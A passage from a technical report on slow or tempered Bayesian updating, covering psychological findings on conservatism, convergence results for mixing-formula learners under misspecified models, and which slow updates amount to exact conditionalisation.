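Vassend instead assumes that an agent can combine pieces of evidence in any order or grouping, and that the effect of one score must not depend on the effect of another. This leaves two kinds of rule. One multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a score for the evidence, as Bayes' rule and power posteriors do. The other adds the score to the weight, then shifts the results by a constant and sets negative weights to zero. The first rules out no hypothesis as long as all the scores are positive, while the second typically rules out some.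 Vassend argues that each is reasonable for some purposes, so this derivation permits tempering but doesn't require it.

### How people update

Psychologists have found that people often learn more slowly than Bayes' rule says they should. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people estimated probabilities from data. The participants usually changed their estimates by less than Bayes' rule requires. This under-reaction did not depend on the prior probabilities, stayed constant as the amount of data increased, and was weaker when each piece of evidence was less informative.

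*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reports that other researchers have replicated the finding widely. It also warns that a single observation cannot distinguish a slow update from a stronger prior than the experimenter assumed. Someone who says 60.4% after one head may have started at 50% and used a power of 0.5, but a perfect Bayesian who started at 39.6% would give the same answer.

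Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, credit Phillips and Edwards with a formula for this behaviour. It moves the old belief a fraction γ of the way to the Bayesian one, which is the same as Soft-Bayes with γ as the rate η. At a rate of 0.52, a head raises A's weight from 50% to 60.4%.

Bervoets and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Benjamin, which found that people under-react more as they receive more observations. This conflicts with the constant under-reaction in the 1966 experiments. A falling γ would produce Benjamin's pattern. He also found that people reach different beliefs depending on whether they see the same data one observation at a time or all at once. The mixing formula, unlike a fixed power, allows for this.

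These findings describe how people learn, but they don't establish that people should learn that way. If the experimenter has stated the true chances and the participants believe them, under-reacting is a mistake. To defend under-reacting, we need to know how well it works when people's assumptions are wrong.

### Where a slow learner's beliefs end up

Bervoets and colleagues studied this for finite sets of hypotheses and possible outcomes. They assume that observations are independent and that every hypothesis gives every outcome a positive probability. The rate γ must fall towards zero as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the agent never effectively stops learning. Rates of 1/n and 1/√n both meet these conditions.

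They prove that, with probability one, the agent's forecast then converges to that of the mixture of hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. If some mixture matches the truth exactly, the forecast converges to the true distribution. If one of the hypotheses is true, the agent's forecast converges to that hypothesis's forecast, as a Bayesian's would.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this is the mixture of 75% A and 25% B from the earlier section on Soft-Bayes. To prove the result, Bervoets and colleagues split each change in the weights into an average movement and random noise, which averages out when γ is small enough. The average movement always improves the expected log-loss of the mixed forecast. The average movement can also stop at other points, such as all the weight on A, but these are unstable, and the hardest part of the proof is showing that the weights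 cannot settle at them.

If the learning rate is constant and low enough, the weights on the hypotheses keep fluctuating but are close to the best mixture nearly all the time. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power still leads to the same single hypothesis as Bayes' rule.

Their main example is a person who believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. Each of this person's hypotheses treats diet and sleep as unrelated, but a mixture of them can represent the connection. The slow learner can therefore come to predict correctly, unlike a Bayesian who settles on one hypothesis.

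Better forecasts do not always mean better answers about which hypothesis is true. One of their examples can be restated with a warning light. Suppose a machine is faulty, and its warning light comes on two thirds of the time when the machine is faulty and one third of the time when it is sound.

| Agent's belief about the light | Bayes' rule ends at | Mixing formula with a falling rate ends at |
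|---|---|---|
| On 10% of the time if faulty, 90% if sound | 0% faulty | 29% faulty |
| On 90% of the time if faulty, 10% if sound | 100% faulty | 71% faulty |

In the first row, the agent has the meaning of the light backwards, and slow learning limits the damage. In the second row, the agent only overestimates how reliable the light is. An agent who follows Bayes' rule then finds the fault, while the slow learner stays unsure for ever. In both rows, the slow learner correctly predicts how often the light will come on.

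The benefit also depends on learning equally slowly from confirming and disconfirming evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, the agent's two hypotheses are that this rate is 75% or 25%, and the agent reacts three times as strongly to flips that confirm its current leaning. Bervoets and colleagues show that the weights then have two stable points. The 75% hypothesis has all the weight at one point and only 30% at the other, where the agent keeps forecasting heads with a probability of 40% however many flips it sees.

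They suggest that the mixing formula could also be used to test the model. If the weights settle on a mixture of hypotheses instead of a single one, and no two hypotheses are identical, then none of them is true. They leave open how many observations the test would need.

### Which slow updates are Bayes' rule in disguise?

An update that looks slow may be exact conditionalisation for an agent with different beliefs about the data. For each update, the table gives the belief that would make it exact conditionalisation.

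| Update | Belief that would make it Bayes' rule | Could an agent reasonably hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power 0.1 on a file that stores each flip ten times | The extra records are copies | Yes |
| Power 0.5 on coins A and B | The recorder gets 24% of flips wrong at random | Yes |
| Coarsened posterior | The record is close to the clean data but may not match it | Yes, though the simple formula is an approximation |
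| Fixed share | Somebody may swap the coin | Yes |
| Forgetting on coins A and B | Swaps become rarer as the agent becomes more confident | Not normally |
| Soft-Bayes | Each hypothesis partly copies the agent's own forecast | Not normally |

The last two are real departures from Bayes' rule, because a coin's behaviour does not normally depend on what the agent believes about it. A power of 0.5 is also a real departure if the agent thinks that the records are accurate and independent and that the coin really is A or B. The agent can tell which case it is in by asking, before the flip, how probable A is given heads. If its answer is 60.4%, it is conditionalising. If its answer is 70% but it plans to move to 60.4%, both the Dutch book and the accuracy argument apply.

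An agent that learns slowly because of a particular doubt could instead state that doubt as a hypothesis, which would let it learn whether the doubt was justified. Suppose the agent uses a power of 0.5 because it suspects recording errors, and then sees 700 heads in 1,000 flips. If the recorder got 24% of flips wrong, a type-A coin should have produced only about 604 recorded heads, and 700 is more than six standard deviations above that. A Bayesian who treated the error rate as unknown would start to trust the records, while the tempered agent would keep discounting them.

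A similar result holds if the agent thinks somebody may swap coin A for coin B after the hundredth flip. Given the losses worked out at the start of the report, the agent should expect tempering with a power of 0.1 to forecast better over 200 flips than plain Bayes' rule on the two fixed coins if the chance of a swap is above about 12%. The accuracy argument can therefore favour tempering once it takes all of the agent's beliefs into account, but it favours adding the swap to the list of hypotheses even more. At a 12% chance of a swap, tempering and plain Bayes' rule both lose about 4.6 more on average than a forecaster who knows which coin is in use, while a Bayesian who includes the swap loses at most about 1.1 more.

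An agent can use that solution only if it can say what might go wrong and roughly how likely that is. Otherwise, a slow update has to be justified by how well it performs across many possible worlds. Soft-Bayes and fixed share have the best support of this kind, since their regret bounds hold for any sequence of observations, whatever the agent believes. An agent that relies on those bounds should use its weights to make forecasts, but should not assume that they are fair odds for betting on which hypothesis is true.
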